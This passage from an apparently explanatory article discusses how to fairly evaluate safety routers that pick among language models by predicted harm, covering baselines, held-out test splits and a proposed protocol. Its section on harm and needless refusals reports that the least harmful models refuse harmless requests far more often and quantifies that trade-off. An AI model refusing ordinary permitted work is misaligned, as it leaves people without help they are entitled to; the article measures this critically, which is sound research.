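and chose the model with the lowest score. Here p(i,x) is the predicted chance that model i would answer x harmfully, and p̄(i) is the average of those predictions for model i. With λ = 1 the router relies fully on its prediction for each request. With λ = 0 it ignores the request and always picks the same model.

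Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using training data only. With held-out categories and two models, the chosen λ was zero in four of the five rotations. The router sent requests to more than one model in 0.5% of cases, and with more models available it never did. A rule that picked the model with the lowest average predicted harm achieved 98% of the router's gain with two models and all of it with more. In most cases the router picked the same model as the honest choice, so the median difference between them was zero.

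*RouterEval* (2025) describes the same limit, in which a router always picks the single model that did best on its training data. Doing so was reasonable here, because predictions learned from old categories were a poor guide to new ones. With random splits, the router varied its choices and beat even the best single model chosen in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. These results support routing when requests stay similar, but give little reason to expect a gain when they change.

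### The case for a demanding standard

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared routers with a "Best Single" baseline, the model with the highest average accuracy "in hindsight". Their benchmark measures accuracy across 33 models and 21 data sets. They trained each router on 70% of the questions and tested it on the other 30%, repeating the split five times.

The argument for using the Best Single as a baseline is that it is a simple alternative that many routers fail to beat. The best routers improved on it by up to 4%, and one matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below the Best Single, GPT-5, even though it had more models to choose from, including GPT-5 itself.

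Hindsight can't explain a shortfall of that size. In the results published by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 averages 65.6% across the ten data sets compared, and the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages 61.5%. With a lead of four points, GPT-5 would almost certainly have been picked from training data too. The leader among the benchmark's 20 smaller models is also ahead by about four points. Bhatti and Vaddina rescored the released results for those smaller models and found that the hindsight baseline had no advantage there. It did have an advantage when they picked a best model separately for each data set. With two models available, hindsight then added 0.3 points of accuracy under random splits and 2.6 points when the data set was new.

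The hindsight choice also protects against false claims of success. Its measured harm rate on a test part is never above the honest choice's, so a router that beats it also beats the honest choice. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, used this asymmetry to test model updates. A company picks the top scorer among several models, then tests whether an update improves on it. If the company reuses the questions it used to pick the winner, any luck in the winner's score makes the update harder to approve. Chen and Li proved that their test wrongly approves an update at most 5% of the time if the company fixed its plans for every update before the selection. Reusing the questions also saves work, because the old model's answers already exist. In one case, 334 new evaluations gave 295 paired comparisons instead of 167.

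The guarantee applies only if deployment queries are of the same kind as the test queries, and it covers only wrongly approved updates, not wrongly rejected ones. A safety team may accept that imbalance if its main worry is adopting a bad router. But the team can't conclude that routing does harm because the router did worse than the single model chosen in hindsight. In the HELM results with new categories, the router did worse than the hindsight choice at every pool size, yet its average harm rate was lower than that of the best model the company could have chosen in advance.

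### Harm and needless refusals

Even an honestly chosen model can rank as the safest because it refuses too much. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of the 44 HELM models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate and ranked 37th of 44 on that measure. The exact rank is uncertain because the two graders' lists of the five models best at avoiding needless refusals had only one model in common. A model can also look safe because it is less capable. On AgentDojo, three models in the safest quarter were below the median at completing the user's task.

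The running example shows how this can change whether a router is worth using. The fallback model, F, would give 1,290 harmful answers a month if it answered every query, while the routed system gives 1,895. If only harmful answers mattered, the company should drop both the router and the default model, D. But suppose F needlessly refuses 5% of ordinary queries and D refuses 1%. The routed system then refuses about 10,200 ordinary queries a month, while F alone would refuse 49,000. Using only F would prevent 605 harmful answers a month but add about 64 needless refusals for each one prevented. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the harm is.

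A random mixture of the two models is a better comparison than either model alone. If harm is the only measure, the mixture can't do better than the safer model, because its harm rate is an average of the two. If needless refusals are measured too, the mixture shows what the company could achieve without looking at the queries. Sending a random 64% of all traffic to F would match the routed system's 1,895 harmful answers but cause about 35,000 needless refusals. By choosing a model for each query, the router achieves the same harm rate with less than a third as many needless refusals.

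### Setting up a fair comparison

Bhatti and Vaddina propose a protocol that fixes the important choices before anyone sees the test results. Extended to cover refusals and uncertainty, it has five steps:

1. State what future traffic the test represents. Random splits suit a product whose requests stay similar, and held-out categories suit one that expects new kinds. Running both shows how much the verdict depends on that assumption.
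2. Choose the single model using training data only, and apply the same rule to the router's settings. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the test data instead, the router appeared to win at every pool size.
3. Score the router and the single model on the same test queries, for needless refusals as well as harm. If they differ on both, add a random mixture of single models.
4. Report the hindsight choice separately, as a reference point that no company could have used.
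5. Repeat the test with different groups of categories held out, and report the spread. On HELM Safety with two models, 200 random groupings gave hindsight advantages mostly between 2.6 and 4.5 points.

*Who Routes the Router* warns that unbalanced sets of models and a narrow range of tasks can mislead evaluators. On AgentDojo, one model was harmful in only 0.2% of scenarios, so even a perfect router that chose a model before the task began could reduce harm by at most two points. A poor result there is weak evidence about a product whose models have different weaknesses.

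Many published comparisons fall short of this standard, sometimes in ways that favor the router. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviewed 2,184 reports on routing and related methods. It judged the baselines adequate in 72% and at high risk of bias in 12%. The high-risk cases were mostly ones where the new method had an advantage, such as a larger budget, that the comparison didn't account for. Only a quarter of the reports gave repeated runs, random seeds or intervals for their main results.

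If researchers released each model's outcome on every query, along with the query's category, outsiders could repeat the comparison with a different baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for safety-routing studies that had released these data and found none. The missing data include the outcomes from Kassem and colleagues' router tests.
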